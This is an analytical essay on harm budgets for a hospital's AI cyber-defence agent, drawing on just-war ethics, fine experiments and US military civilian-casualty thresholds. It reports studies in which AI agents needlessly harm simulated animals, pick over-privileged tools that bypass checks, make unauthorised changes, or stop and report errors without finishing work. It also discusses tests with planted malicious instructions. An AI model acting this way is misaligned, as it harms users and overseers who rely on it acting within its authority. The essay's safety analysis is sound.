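Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan would rely on necessity wherever people cannot agree about proportionality. A budget does not test for necessity, because its ledger records the charge for the action an agent takes and nothing about the alternatives. Suppose an intruder gets into the hospital's laboratory network early in the month, when the agent still has all 200 user-hours. If nobody stops the intruder, staff will lose 1,000 user-hours. The agent can disconnect the whole network, which takes 100 user-hours from staff, or block one server, which takes 20.

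If both responses are certain to work, disconnecting the network is within the budget and proportionate, since it prevents ten times the harm it causes. It is still wrong, because staff lose 80 user-hours unnecessarily.

In *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Hurka treats necessity and proportionality as independent conditions, as McMahan does, but also describes necessity as a comparative version of proportionality. This matters because less harmful alternatives often achieve less, so we have to judge whether the extra benefit of the harsher option justifies its extra harm.

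### When the gentler option may fail

McMahan reaches a similar view. An act may be unnecessary, he writes, if an alternative is only slightly less likely to succeed but would cause bystanders much less expected harm. Suppose disconnecting the network stops the intruder 99% of the time and blocking the server stops it 90% of the time. The expected losses in user-hours are:

| Response | Caused by the agent | Caused by the intruder | Total |
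|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Block one server | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Disconnect the network | 100 | 10 | 110 |

Disconnecting the network causes 80 more user-hours of harm than blocking the server and prevents 90 more. On a plain total it is slightly better. But Hurka argues that harm we cause counts for somewhat more than harm we merely allow, and McMahan requires the harm prevented to be substantially greater. The rate $k$ from the proportionality test can express this. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the harms caused by the harsher and gentler options, $p_1$ and $p_2$ their chances of success, and $L$ the threatened loss, the harsher option is necessary only if

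$$H_1-H_2\le k\,(p_1-p_2)\,L$$

With $k=1$, the right-hand side is 90 and the agent may disconnect the network. With $k=0.5$, it is 45 and the agent should block the server instead. If the intruder threatened 5,000 user-hours rather than 1,000, the right-hand side would be 225 even with $k=0.5$, and disconnecting would be justified. A low $k$ is harder to justify when the same staff would suffer under either option, because the harsher option then spares them a larger expected loss than it imposes.

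The agent may also be able to try the gentler option first, provided it can tell when that option has failed. Suppose it blocks the server, disconnects the network only if the block fails, and the late disconnection works 90% of the time. The expected harm is then 40 user-hours, 30 from the agent and 10 from the intruder, which is far less than from either response alone. Hurka warns that trying gentler means first can backfire, as when failed diplomacy gives an aggressor time to strengthen its army. In this example, trying the block first causes less expected harm than immediate disconnection unless the delay makes the later disconnection fail more than 80% of the time.

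Ranking the options by total user-hours can still put them in the wrong order. On McMahan's account, an act can be necessary even if it causes more harm overall than an alternative, as long as less of the harm falls on people who are not liable to it. If a contractor knowingly let the intruder in, cutting off the contractor for 50 hours could be better than cutting off a nurse for 20.

### Precautions before weighing

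Under Additional Protocol I, military planners must reduce incidental harm before they weigh the harm that remains. The duty covers only feasible precautions, which a 1980 treaty protocol on incendiary weapons defines as those "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military ones.

Suppose a daytime strike on an arms depot would kill 20 civilians, while a night strike would kill five, with the same military effect and no extra danger to the attacker. The daytime strike would be unlawful even if 20 deaths were not excessive and fell within a limit of 30 deaths per strike.

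Under human rights law, the inquiry also covers decisions made before force is used. In March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish republican armed group. The soldiers believed that the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off by remote control, but the suspects were unarmed and carried no detonator, and the car contained no bomb. Under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may use lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary" for a purpose such as protecting people from unlawful violence.

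In *McCann and Others v United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. They had let the suspects enter Gibraltar instead of stopping them at the border. They had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, and they had used soldiers trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead. The dissenting judges thought the majority had relied on hindsight.

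An AI agent can go wrong in the same way. *SecODD* (2026), which adapts a safety concept from self-driving vehicles to cyber defence, describes an agent that sees a critical server renaming many files. The agent mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server, which disrupts a service for customers. The server was running an approved data migration that nobody had entered into the agent's information about planned changes. Given what the agent knew, isolation might have passed both a necessity test and a budget check. The proposed remedies apply earlier, by requiring two independent signs of ransomware before the agent isolates anything and by reducing its authority when information about planned changes is missing.

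### Can an allowance become a licence?

An unspent budget might also change how people behave. Managers who have allowed for 200 user-hours of disruption may stop asking whether a particular outage could have been avoided. The best-known evidence for this effect comes from a study of parents who were late to collect their children.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped it after 12 weeks. The average number of late pick-ups per centre per week was:

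| Centres | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not specify a penalty for lateness, so parents had reason to fear something worse than a small fine if they were often late. Once the fine was introduced, they could infer that nothing worse would happen. Another explanation is that parents came to see lateness as a service they could buy, and no longer felt guilty about it. Gneezy and Rustichini do not claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect a very large one would stop people from coming late.

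Later evidence is mixed. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) examines a French town that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. Unlike the centres in Haifa, the town had consulted parents beforehand and explained the trouble that lateness caused for staff. The fine also rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The figures compare one year with the next, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. In online surveys describing similar situations, respondents also said that a fine would make them come late less often, but these answers are weaker evidence than records of what parents did.

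The timing of a charge may also matter. In *Fee vs Fine*, participants had the chance to take money. A fee paid beforehand reduced the total taken, while an equal fine imposed afterwards had no significant effect. Some participants took more when they faced a penalty, and others stopped taking any.

A harm budget resembles the fee in that the software deducts the charge before the agent acts. Its hard limit is somewhat like the French town's threat of exclusion. But the participants paid the fee themselves, whereas an outage deducted from a budget has no consequence for the manager until the balance runs low. If the balance resets every month, the manager also gains nothing by saving it. A licence effect among managers is therefore plausible, although none of these experiments involved a harm budget.

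### Do agents choose the least harmful means?

Experiments on people cannot settle how AI agents would treat an allowance. The closest test is a farming game in *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), in which nine language models drove tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, usually using two units of fuel. Each tractor had enough fuel to harvest the whole field without hitting anything, so killing an animal was never necessary.

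The models' briefing included one line about being scored partly on their morality. Even so, the share of encounters in which they drove over the animal ranged from 0.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for GPT-4o mini. In about a fifth of cases, going around required no extra fuel, but some models still drove over the animal. Without the line about morality, six models that had mostly spared animals drove over at least 84% of them.

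The results also included something like a licence effect. When the briefing contained four lines about how the tractor works, the share of animals driven over rose from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 61% of the cases where Gemini killed an animal, it cited in its reasoning the rule that the tractor flattens things for free. Brazilek and colleagues could not trace the change to any single line, so the flattening rule was not the only cause.

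Counting harm in the score worked much better than a general appeal to morality. When the briefing said that treatment of animals would affect the score, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each drove over fewer than 1% of the animals. This suggests that an agent may avoid harm when every unit of harm counts against it. A ceiling alone does not have this effect, because harm below the ceiling carries no penalty.

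Other tests measure whether agents use more powerful tools than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. To change an employee's manager, for example, a model could use the normal personnel form or write directly to the database and bypass its checks. All six tools could do the job, but the three ordinary ones returned a temporary error the first time the model tried them.

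Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks before they had tried all the ordinary ones. In healthcare tasks, the rate ranged from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.6% for Qwen3-8B. Models did this more often after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 began with a powerful tool in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

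Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of needlessly powerful tools. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate at which it used needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. When Yang and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B to prefer less powerful tools, that rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the tasks with eight models. They added a label to each tool showing how powerful it was, an instruction to use the least power needed, or both. Qwen3.5-397B improved the most:

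| Added to the prompt | Tasks with any use of a powerful tool | Tasks finished without one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 39.3% | 51.1% |

For most models, labels alone mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the model had tried every ordinary one once. Those uses were still avoidable, since every ordinary tool worked on the second attempt. Even under the best conditions, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of tasks without a powerful tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, seldom used a powerful tool, but without added guidance it finished only 20% of tasks because it usually reported the errors and stopped. In the hospital case, stopping would avoid a needless outage but leave the intruder in the network.

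A powerful tool creates a risk of harm but doesn't always cause it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured actual side effects in 201 simulated office tasks with 11 models. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent also made changes the user had not authorised. Several models in these studies are now a few releases behind, so current rates may be lower. But the differences between models and the effect of small prompt changes are good reasons not to rely on an agent's own restraint.

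### Choosing the plan before checking the budget

An operator can avoid much of this problem by pairing the ceiling with a duty to minimise harm, as safety regulators do when they require firms to reduce risk as far as is reasonable. The software would apply the tests in this order:

1. List the plans that could deal with the problem, including combinations such as trying a gentle response first.
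2. Choose the least harmful plan that would work. If a gentler plan is less reliable, compare the extra harm of the harsher plan with its extra benefit.
3. Compare the chosen plan with doing nothing, and reject it if the harm is disproportionate.
4. Check the charge against the budget, and ask a person if it does not fit.

Choosing the plan before checking the budget matters most when the budget is nearly empty. Suppose an intruder threatens 5,000 user-hours and moves too fast for the agent to try blocking one server first, so disconnecting the network is justified. Disconnection would use 100 user-hours of the budget, but only 50 remain. An agent that checked the budget first would rule out disconnection and block the server, and nobody would learn that the budget had prevented a better response. If it chose the plan first, it would ask a person to approve the disconnection, and could block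 the server while it waited.

When the budget is ample, the remaining balance should not affect which plan the agent chooses. An operator can check this by replaying the same intrusion with 120 user-hours left and then with 200. If the agent chooses a harsher plan when it has more left, it is treating the budget as permission to do avoidable harm. The operator could then hide the balance from the model that proposes plans. However, seeing the balance may also restrain the agent, since the agents in Heng's experiment used fewer commands when they could see a running count.

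Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, built part of such a system. Their software looks for a sequence of tool calls that would reach the user's goal and gives each possible sequence $\pi$ a score:

$$\text{score}(\pi)=\sum_{i\in\pi}c_i+\lambda\sum_{i\in\pi}r_i$$

Each step has a cost $c_i$ of 1. The risk weight $r_i$ is 0 for harmless steps such as reading a file, 1 for reversible changes and 4 for steps that are irreversible, transfer money or affect outsiders. The operator chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much risk matters compared with speed, and the software picks the sequence with the lowest score.

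Suppose an agent can finish a task in one high-risk step or four harmless ones. The software picks the option with the lower score. With $\lambda=0$, the scores are 1 and 4, so it picks the high-risk step. With $\lambda=2$, the paper's default, the scores are 9 and 4, so it picks the harmless steps. At that setting, the risk adds 8 to the step's score, so the software would still choose the high-risk step over a harmless route more than eight steps longer.

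The software also hides a risky tool from the agent until a trusted source confirms that its use is authorised. For instance, an agent cannot send an email until the recipient has been verified. Iyer and Babu tested the system on 182 simulated office tasks, with malicious instructions planted in some of the emails and files. At the default setting, the agent completed every task and never followed a planted instruction to use a high-risk tool. A similar system without risk weights or authorisation checks let 25% of these attacks succeed. The rates were the same when seven commercial and open models chose the tools.

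No attack succeeded at any value of $\lambda$, including zero, because the authorisation check was enough to stop them. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether the risk weights prevent attacks. The weights mainly affected how many tasks the agent completed. At $\lambda=0.5$ it completed only 89%, because the software kept choosing short, dangerous routes that the authorisation check then blocked.

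The choice of weights is also somewhat arbitrary. Iyer and Babu say 4 is the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step use more of the budget than two medium-risk ones, but 3 would do that too. They acknowledge they wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and have not tried the system on an independent benchmark. When attackers could forge an authorisation, 25% of attacks succeeded again. The system does not prevent misuse of a tool after authorisation, and its labels miss steps that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

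To use this method, the hospital would have to replace the risk weights with expected harm, since deleting one file and deleting a whole archive could both have a weight of 4. It would still need a separate proportionality test for cases like the cryptocurrency miner, because the score doesn't measure how much the goal is worth.

Any such method is also limited to the plans the agent considers. If the agent never thinks of blocking a single server, disconnecting the whole network will look necessary. The hospital can reduce this risk by listing milder responses to each common type of intrusion in advance and requiring the agent to compare them before it proposes anything harsher.

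## Does harm already done use up the allowance?

When the hospital's agent has used all 200 of its user-hours, it must stop or ask, even if one more short outage would finish the job. Under the ledger, past harm therefore counts against further harm. Philosophers of war disagree about whether this is right, and some already use the term "proportionality budget".

Uzan (2020) sets out the standard case in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*. A country is fighting a war to prevent 50,000 deaths, which would justify killing up to 10,000 innocent people. It has killed 10,000 without achieving its goal, but it could now achieve it by killing 1,000 more. The first 10,000 deaths are sunk costs, meaning that no later decision can undo them. If the country stops, those deaths will have achieved nothing, but if it continues, the total will rise to 11,000, which is above the original limit.

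### Four answers

Uzan uses four labels from the philosopher Victor Tadros for the possible answers:

- Quota: past deaths count in full, so the country must stop if the total would exceed the original limit. Moellendorf (2015), in *Ending Wars*, and Fabre (2014), in *War Exit*, argue for this view.
- Discount: past deaths count against further killing, but each counts for less than a future death. Lazar (2018), in *Moral Sunk Costs*, defends a version of this.
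- Prospect: past deaths do not count at all. McMahan (2015), in *Proportionality and Time*, defends this view, with one exception.
- Addition: past deaths count in favour of continuing, so a higher total becomes acceptable. McMahan's exception is a restricted form of this view, and Uzan is open to a slightly broader one.

A single formula covers all four. If $B$ is the original limit, $D$ is the number of deaths so far and $x$ is the weight of a past death compared with a future one, the number of further deaths the country may cause is

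$$B_{\text{now}}=B-xD$$

The weights for Discount and Addition below are Uzan's examples:

| View | Weight $x$ | Further deaths allowed | May the country cause 1,000 more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 1 | 0 | No |
| Discount | 0.8 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Prospect | 0 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Addition | −0.2 | 12,000 | Yes |

Under Discount, the answer depends on the weight. With any $x$ above 0.9, the country would have to stop.

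Rodin (2015), in *The War Trap*, calls this kind of situation a "sunk-cost dilemma". On a forward-looking assessment, the country may continue the war, even though the war as a whole is unjust.

### The case for looking only forward

McMahan was first attracted to Quota but changed his mind largely because of arguments from Tadros. His main example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Assume that saving five people justifies killing two but not three. The bystander pulls the switch, which malfunctions and kills two people standing nearby. She repairs it in time to try again, but a second pull would kill the person on the side track, bringing the total killed to three.

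Quota forbids the second pull. McMahan objects that the bystander now faces the same choice as before, one death against five. He then imagines that she runs to help the two victims while a stranger repairs the switch and pulls it. The stranger has killed nobody, so the stranger's act seems proportionate. It is hard to see why the same act, with the same results, would be wrong for the bystander. Likewise, if one country stopped fighting a war when it reached its limit, another could fight for the same cause without counting the first country's killings.

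McMahan accepts that saving five people does not justify three deaths. But after the malfunction, the first two deaths were already disproportionate because they had achieved nothing. Both remaining outcomes are bad, but killing a third person and saving the five is better than leaving two dead and the five unsaved.

A strict quota can also forbid a tiny loss that would bring a great benefit. McMahan imagines a government that should spend no more than $1 million to save one life. It has a method that costs a penny per attempt and works 99.99% of the time, but through incredible bad luck it fails 10 billion times, at a total cost of $100 million. If the next attempt still has a 99.99% chance of success, refusing to spend another penny would be absurd, yet Quota requires it. The hospital's ledger has the same defect, because an agent with a balance of zero may not cut off five people for an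 hour to prevent a loss of 1,000 user-hours.

McMahan's exception concerns people who died for a just cause. He argues that if their side achieves the cause, this partly redeems their deaths, because they did not die in vain. Redemption is an extra good, so past losses can justify somewhat more harm than the cause alone could. But McMahan applies this mainly to harming people who wrongly fight against the cause, and he gives redemption little or no weight as a reason to harm innocent people.

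Fabre replies with a dilemma. If redemption alone can justify killing, people become liable to be killed for the sake of the dead, which could permit killing as punishment. If redemption can justify killing only alongside the original cause, it adds nothing to the justification. This overlooks the possibility that redemption could not justify a killing by itself but might still decide a close case.

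Uzan thinks redemption might justify a few innocent deaths, such as 100 on top of a further 10,000, but warns against giving it much weight. If each dead soldier justified killing another 100 civilians, 10,000 dead soldiers would add a million deaths to the allowance. The hospital's agent cannot appeal to redemption at all, because the clerks who lost service did not give it up for a cause.

### The case for counting past harm

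Moellendorf replies that the bystander's choice can also be described in a way that includes the past. In McMahan's figures, she can kill two people and let five die, or kill three and save five. Killing three to save five is disproportionate by assumption, so the example gives no compelling reason to leave out the first two deaths. But even with the past included, seven people die if she stops and three if she continues. The reply also doesn't explain why the stranger may pull the switch.

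A stronger objection is that Prospect never limits the total harm. In Fabre's example, a country may cause up to 15,000 deaths to repel an invasion. After 10,000 deaths and almost no gain, it learns that 8,000 more would bring victory. Since 8,000 is below 15,000, Prospect permits the country to continue, and the total reaches 18,000. The original limit protected the last 3,000 people, who lose that protection only because the war went badly. Moellendorf adds that, under Prospect, it would be a conceptual mistake to call the long war in Afghanistan disproportionate because of its cumulative harm.

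Defenders of Quota also have an answer to cases like the penny. According to Lazar, Moellendorf suggests that we should sometimes revise the original judgement and conclude that the goal was worth slightly more than we thought. Lazar objects that a run of bad luck would require another revision after every failure. The limit would then rise each time someone reached it, so it would no longer be a quota.

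### Claims that weaken

Lazar's own view starts from two kinds of reason to save people. Their well-being has value, which stays the same however many rescue attempts have failed. They also have claims on us as moral equals, and these claims weaken as others suffer for their sake. After several failures, the people in danger have already had a fair chance of rescue, and others may have sacrificed more for them than they could give in return.

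For example, the goal might at first justify 10,000 deaths, 6,000 because of the well-being at stake and 4,000 because of people's claims. If the claims lose half their weight with every 10,000 deaths, the goal justifies 8,000 more deaths after the first 10,000 and 7,000 more after 20,000, but never fewer than the 6,000 justified by well-being.

Uzan's formula does not capture this. With a fixed weight of 0.8, the allowance runs out after 12,500 deaths, and any further risk becomes impermissible. Lazar's version avoids that result but doesn't cap total deaths. With these numbers, a war could continue indefinitely as long as each new attempt was expected to cause no more than 6,000 deaths.

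In one of Lazar's cases, two trolleys are each heading for five people, and we have time to help only one group. Three people have already died in failed attempts to save one group, while nobody has yet tried to save the other. Lazar thinks we have stronger reason to help the group that has not yet had a chance. If so, Prospect is incomplete. But having stronger reason to help one group than another does not show that we should ever stop trying to save a group when it is the only one that needs help.

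### How much harm could accumulate?

Lazar tests Prospect with a lever that works by chance. In one version, each pull has a 50% chance of sending the trolley to a safe track. Otherwise the trolley kills one person, loops round and heads for the five again, while someone new takes the victim's place. If saving five lives justifies at most one death, each pull is exactly at the limit, because on average it causes 0.5 deaths and saves 2.5 lives. Prospect therefore permits the hundredth pull, after 99 deaths, on the same grounds as the first.

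Uzan replies that such a run is extremely unlikely. On average, one person dies before the lever works, and the chance of 100 or more deaths is about 1 in 10³⁰. If the lever worked only 10% of the time, nine people would die on average, but then none of the four views would permit even the first pull, because on average it would kill 0.9 people and save only 0.5.

The difference between the views is still larger than Uzan suggests. In another example, each battle kills 10,000 invading soldiers and has a 50% chance of ending the invasion. Uzan calculates an average total of 15,000 deaths under Prospect, but the correct average is 20,000. Ignoring past deaths therefore doubles the average harm compared with a quota of 10,000, even when every forecast is accurate.

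Forecasts in war are often inaccurate, and Uzan thinks the real danger is that leaders overestimate their chances. McMahan agrees that a government whose forecasts keep failing is almost certainly incompetent or biased rather than unlucky, so each failure should reduce trust in its next forecast.

A few failures can sharply reduce trust in an agent's estimates. Suppose the hospital's agent estimates that restarting a server removes an intruder 90% of the time. The hospital is 90% sure that this is right, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is only 10%. After two failed restarts, it should be just 10% sure of the agent's estimate, and the chance that a third restart will work is 18%. So even under Prospect, past failures can be a good reason to stop, because they are evidence about whether the next attempt will work.

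### What an empty balance should mean

All four views concern the pursuit of a single goal, whereas the hospital's monthly budget adds up outages from unrelated intrusions. Suppose the agent uses all 200 user-hours against an intruder in the laboratory, and two weeks later ransomware reaches the pharmacy. Stopping the ransomware is worth as much as it would have been with a full balance. Lazar similarly argues about the trolley that if five different people are in danger after a failed attempt, the earlier death does not weaken their claims. An empty monthly balance therefore does not show that the next disconnection would be disproportionate.

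A budget for one incident fits the dispute better. Under Quota, the agent stops when it reaches the limit. Under Prospect, it continues as long as the next step is worth its expected harm. Under Lazar's view, each failure raises the benefit needed to justify the same harm in the next step.

Such a ledger has to belong to the incident rather than to the agent. If every agent had its own allowance, an agent that had used up its allowance could hand the incident to another that hadn't used any. This would be like the stranger at the switch, except that the operator would have arranged for the stranger to be there.

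There is also a moral reason to keep a running total for each person harmed. Lazar imagines a repeated trolley case in which everyone at risk faces brief but searing pain instead of death, and the same person is on the loop every time. Eventually it becomes wrong to keep hurting that person for the sake of the five. The hospital's pharmacists could similarly object if the agent cut them off in every incident, even if the incidents were unrelated.

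Lazar would mostly put harm that incompetent or malicious people cause on their own "moral ledger", because otherwise a saboteur could deliberately use up a budget. In the hospital's case, an intruder might trigger false alarms until the agent had no user-hours left for a real attack.

Lazar also suggests that a very unlikely harm should count for less than one that we could have expected. A ledger that counts expected harm already does this. An action with a 1% chance of losing 1,000 user-hours uses 10 user-hours of the allowance, whether or not the loss occurs. The hospital should still record the harm that occurs, because frequent losses that were rated unlikely are a sign that the estimates are wrong.

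### Grounds for replenishment

The four views allow different grounds for renewing a budget during an incident:

- Under Quota, the operator must show that the original limit was mistaken or that more is now at stake, for example because the intruder has reached intensive care.
- Under Prospect, a fresh estimate showing that the next step is worth its harm is enough.
- Under Discount, the same kind of estimate is enough, but each renewal should be harder to justify than the last.
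- Under Addition, the harm already done is itself a ground for renewal. A manager who approved another outage so that earlier ones would not be "wasted" would be reasoning this way, and McMahan's restriction rules it out for harm to innocent staff.

On all of these views, nobody can make harm acceptable just by approving it. McMahan's stranger may pull the switch because doing so saves five people, though it kills one, and being new to the scene doesn't add to that justification. A manager's approval likewise doesn't make a disproportionate outage proportionate. But a manager can give a second opinion on estimates that have just proved wrong, which is a good reason not to let an agent renew its own budget.

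Uzan argues that leaders who exhaust a budget must find out why their estimate was wrong, and whether they were negligent, before deciding what to do next. Suppose 10,000 deaths have achieved only 10% of the goal. If this was bad luck and the original estimate still holds, achieving the remaining 90% will take about 9,000 more lives. If the losses so far are typical of what the goal requires, it will take about 90,000 more, and every view except an extreme form of Addition requires the country to stop. A request to replenish an agent's budget should therefore compare the predicted and actual harm of each attempt, explain the difference and give a new forecast.

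An intruder may not leave time for such a review, so the hospital should decide in advance what the agent may do while it waits. McMahan defends planning to exceed a limit, although it can look like bad faith. In his example, a switch operator learns to repair a switch in case it malfunctions. Her preparation is sensible, even though she would use the skill only after the switch had already killed people.

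On one account, renewals must also be acceptable to those who will bear the harm. Moellendorf (2023), in *Two Conceptions of the Proportionality Budget for Jus Ex Bello*, compares a budget that balances total value against total harm with one based on a principle that we could justify to the people who might suffer and die. He argues that the second is stricter, both at the start of a war and when deciding whether to continue it.

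### Do monthly resets have a moral basis?

The date doesn't matter in any of these views. Suppose the agent has used 200 user-hours against an intruder by 31 January and still hasn't removed it. On 1 February, a reset gives it another 200 for the same intruder. Under Quota, that is too much, because harm counts equally whenever it occurs. Under Prospect, a disconnection that is right on 1 February was probably right the night before, and waiting only gave the intruder more time.

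Time can matter indirectly, because people recover. Staff who fell behind during an outage in January may have caught up by March, so a second outage would do them less harm then than on the day after the first. That supports restoring the budget gradually as backlogs clear, but not restoring any allowance for permanent harms such as deaths or leaked records. Managers can also use a monthly date as a reminder to review the ledger without refilling the budget.

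An unused allowance doesn't justify more harm later. Moellendorf imagines a country that is halfway through a war and has used only 20% of its permitted killings. It has no reason to expect the second half to be harder. If it adopted a strategy that used the other 80%, much of that killing would be unnecessary. By the same reasoning, the hospital has no reason to carry unused user-hours forward after a quiet month, and several quiet months suggest that its limit is too high.

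### A false principle that may still be a useful rule

An operator could still adopt Quota as a safeguard, even though it leads to implausible conclusions in the trolley and penny cases. Once in place, the limit works even if the agent misjudges its chances.

Suppose an intruder will cost staff 1,000 user-hours if the agent gives up, and does no damage while the agent is still trying. Each attempt to remove it costs 100 user-hours, and the agent believes that each has a 50% chance of success. Without a quota, the agent never revises this belief and keeps trying until it succeeds. With a quota of 200 user-hours, it stops after two attempts. The average total loss in user-hours, including any damage by the intruder, is:

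| True chance of success per attempt | Without a quota | With a quota of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 400 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 1,098 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 1,158 |

The quota doubles the average loss if the agent is right, but if the agent is badly wrong, the quota prevents most of the loss and caps the total at 1,200.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Prospect, because a sensible agent would not still believe in a 50% chance after ten failures in a row. But the agent that made the bad estimate would also have to revise it, and if it is biased about its chances, it may explain away each failure. Lazar notes that many people treat sunk costs as a reason to continue, and a quota guards against that mistake too.

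How well a quota works depends on the judgement of whoever sets it. Uzan points out that leaders who declare that their cause justifies almost any sacrifice can set a limit so high that it never stops them. Uzan adds that it is debatable whether people abuse the other views more often than the quota view, and none of these philosophers offers systematic evidence either way.

The case for a quota is probably stronger for an AI agent than for a government. Software can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices, and a person can lift its limit in minutes if the next step is clearly worthwhile. The hospital can therefore make the agent stop at 200 user-hours without believing that the 201st would be wrong. But if nobody answers the agent's request to lift the limit in time, the quota works as a ban, and a well-calibrated agent will sometimes have to give up when one more attempt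 would probably have worked.

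## What happened when numerical harm limits were used in practice?

A hospital that makes its agent stop at 200 user-hours relies on that limit to work under pressure. Armed forces, banks and fishing regulators have used numerical limits on harm for decades, and some of those limits failed when they were most needed.

The best-known military example is the US threshold for expected civilian deaths, the non-combatant cut-off value (NCV). According to Defense Daily, a trade publication, it grew out of a failed attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. US forces found Omar in Kandahar with an armed Predator drone, but a military lawyer in Florida ruled out a strike because the four people around him might be civilians. Peter Gersten, the Air Force officer who headed the Predator operations cell, was sure the four were bodyguards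 but could not prove it. Omar drove away, and US forces never caught him.

A few months later, US Central Command, which was running the war, held a conference to set limits in advance. Gersten says the main purpose was to stop lawyers and others from second-guessing commanders. On his account, the limits were meant to permit strikes as much as to restrict them. If the limit was six and a commander counted four civilians, the lawyers would have to back down.

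The limit was 30 civilian deaths during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Later it varied with the target. Gersten recalls that it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. When the value was zero, a commander who expected even one civilian death had to ask for permission, but such deaths were not always forbidden. The Pentagon removed NCVs from its doctrine in 2018 because, a spokesman said, it had not found them "either effective or useful".

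### Requests that nobody refused

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, reads the NCV as an escalation threshold that determines which commander must judge a strike. That commander still has to decide whether the harm would be excessive, so a strike can be lawful or unlawful whether it falls above or below the number. His reading fits the procedure Defense Daily describes, in which a request to exceed the number could go to the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defense secretary or even the president.

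The procedure protects civilians only if the senior commander is willing to refuse. In 2015 and 2016 Gersten was a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State. When he expected a strike to need a value of 14 or 15, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for it. Gersten says Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and never questioned the request. Gersten's immediate superior eventually told Gersten to stop calling him and go straight to Central Command.

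The *New York Times* reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes in Iraq that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians each. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had to approve these strikes, and he approved them all.

Officers may have asked only when they had a strong case, so a perfect approval rate doesn't prove that the reviews were a formality. Better evidence would be whether the senior commander ever asked for a smaller bomb or a later strike. Gersten recalls that Austin never questioned him, which suggests that Austin did not, at least in urgent cases. Gersten understood Austin to be telling him to use his own judgement about proportionality. If so, the threshold didn't provide the second opinion it was supposed to. This is one officer's recollection, and he adds that the discussion could take hours when there was time.

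A threshold can reduce harm even if nobody ever refuses a request, because an officer has to decide whether a strike is worth asking a general to approve. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without an NCV or something like it, nothing forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, said there was "strong evidence" that lower NCVs led to better outcomes for civilians.

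Woods may well be right, but the article gives no figures for this. Commanders probably set low values when they have time to wait for a clear shot and high values in urgent city battles, where more civilians would die under any rule. Anyone comparing low-value and high-value campaigns would have to separate the effect of the value from the effect of the type of fighting.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thinks the zero value backfired by prolonging the war and giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. The hospital's limit had the same drawback in the ransomware case. Deptula doesn't estimate how many deaths the longer war caused, so it is unclear from the article which effect was larger.

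### Predictions without a count

An NCV limited the number of civilian deaths predicted for a strike. Planners made this prediction using population data and software that modelled the effects of different weapons. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst who later investigated strikes for the United Nations, says the military never compared these predictions with the actual deaths. It stopped on-the-ground investigations of strikes in Afghanistan in 2015. In 2003, Garlasco's own team had used old census figures to estimate the number of people near Iraqi targets.

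Garlasco points out that if the predictions are too high, commanders may hold back from strikes that would kill few people, and if they are too low, commanders may use too much force. The Pentagon replied that so many factors affect civilian deaths that it is generally impractical to measure how well one estimation tool reduces them. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, called such measurement practical and necessary because he had seen predictions and outcomes differ.

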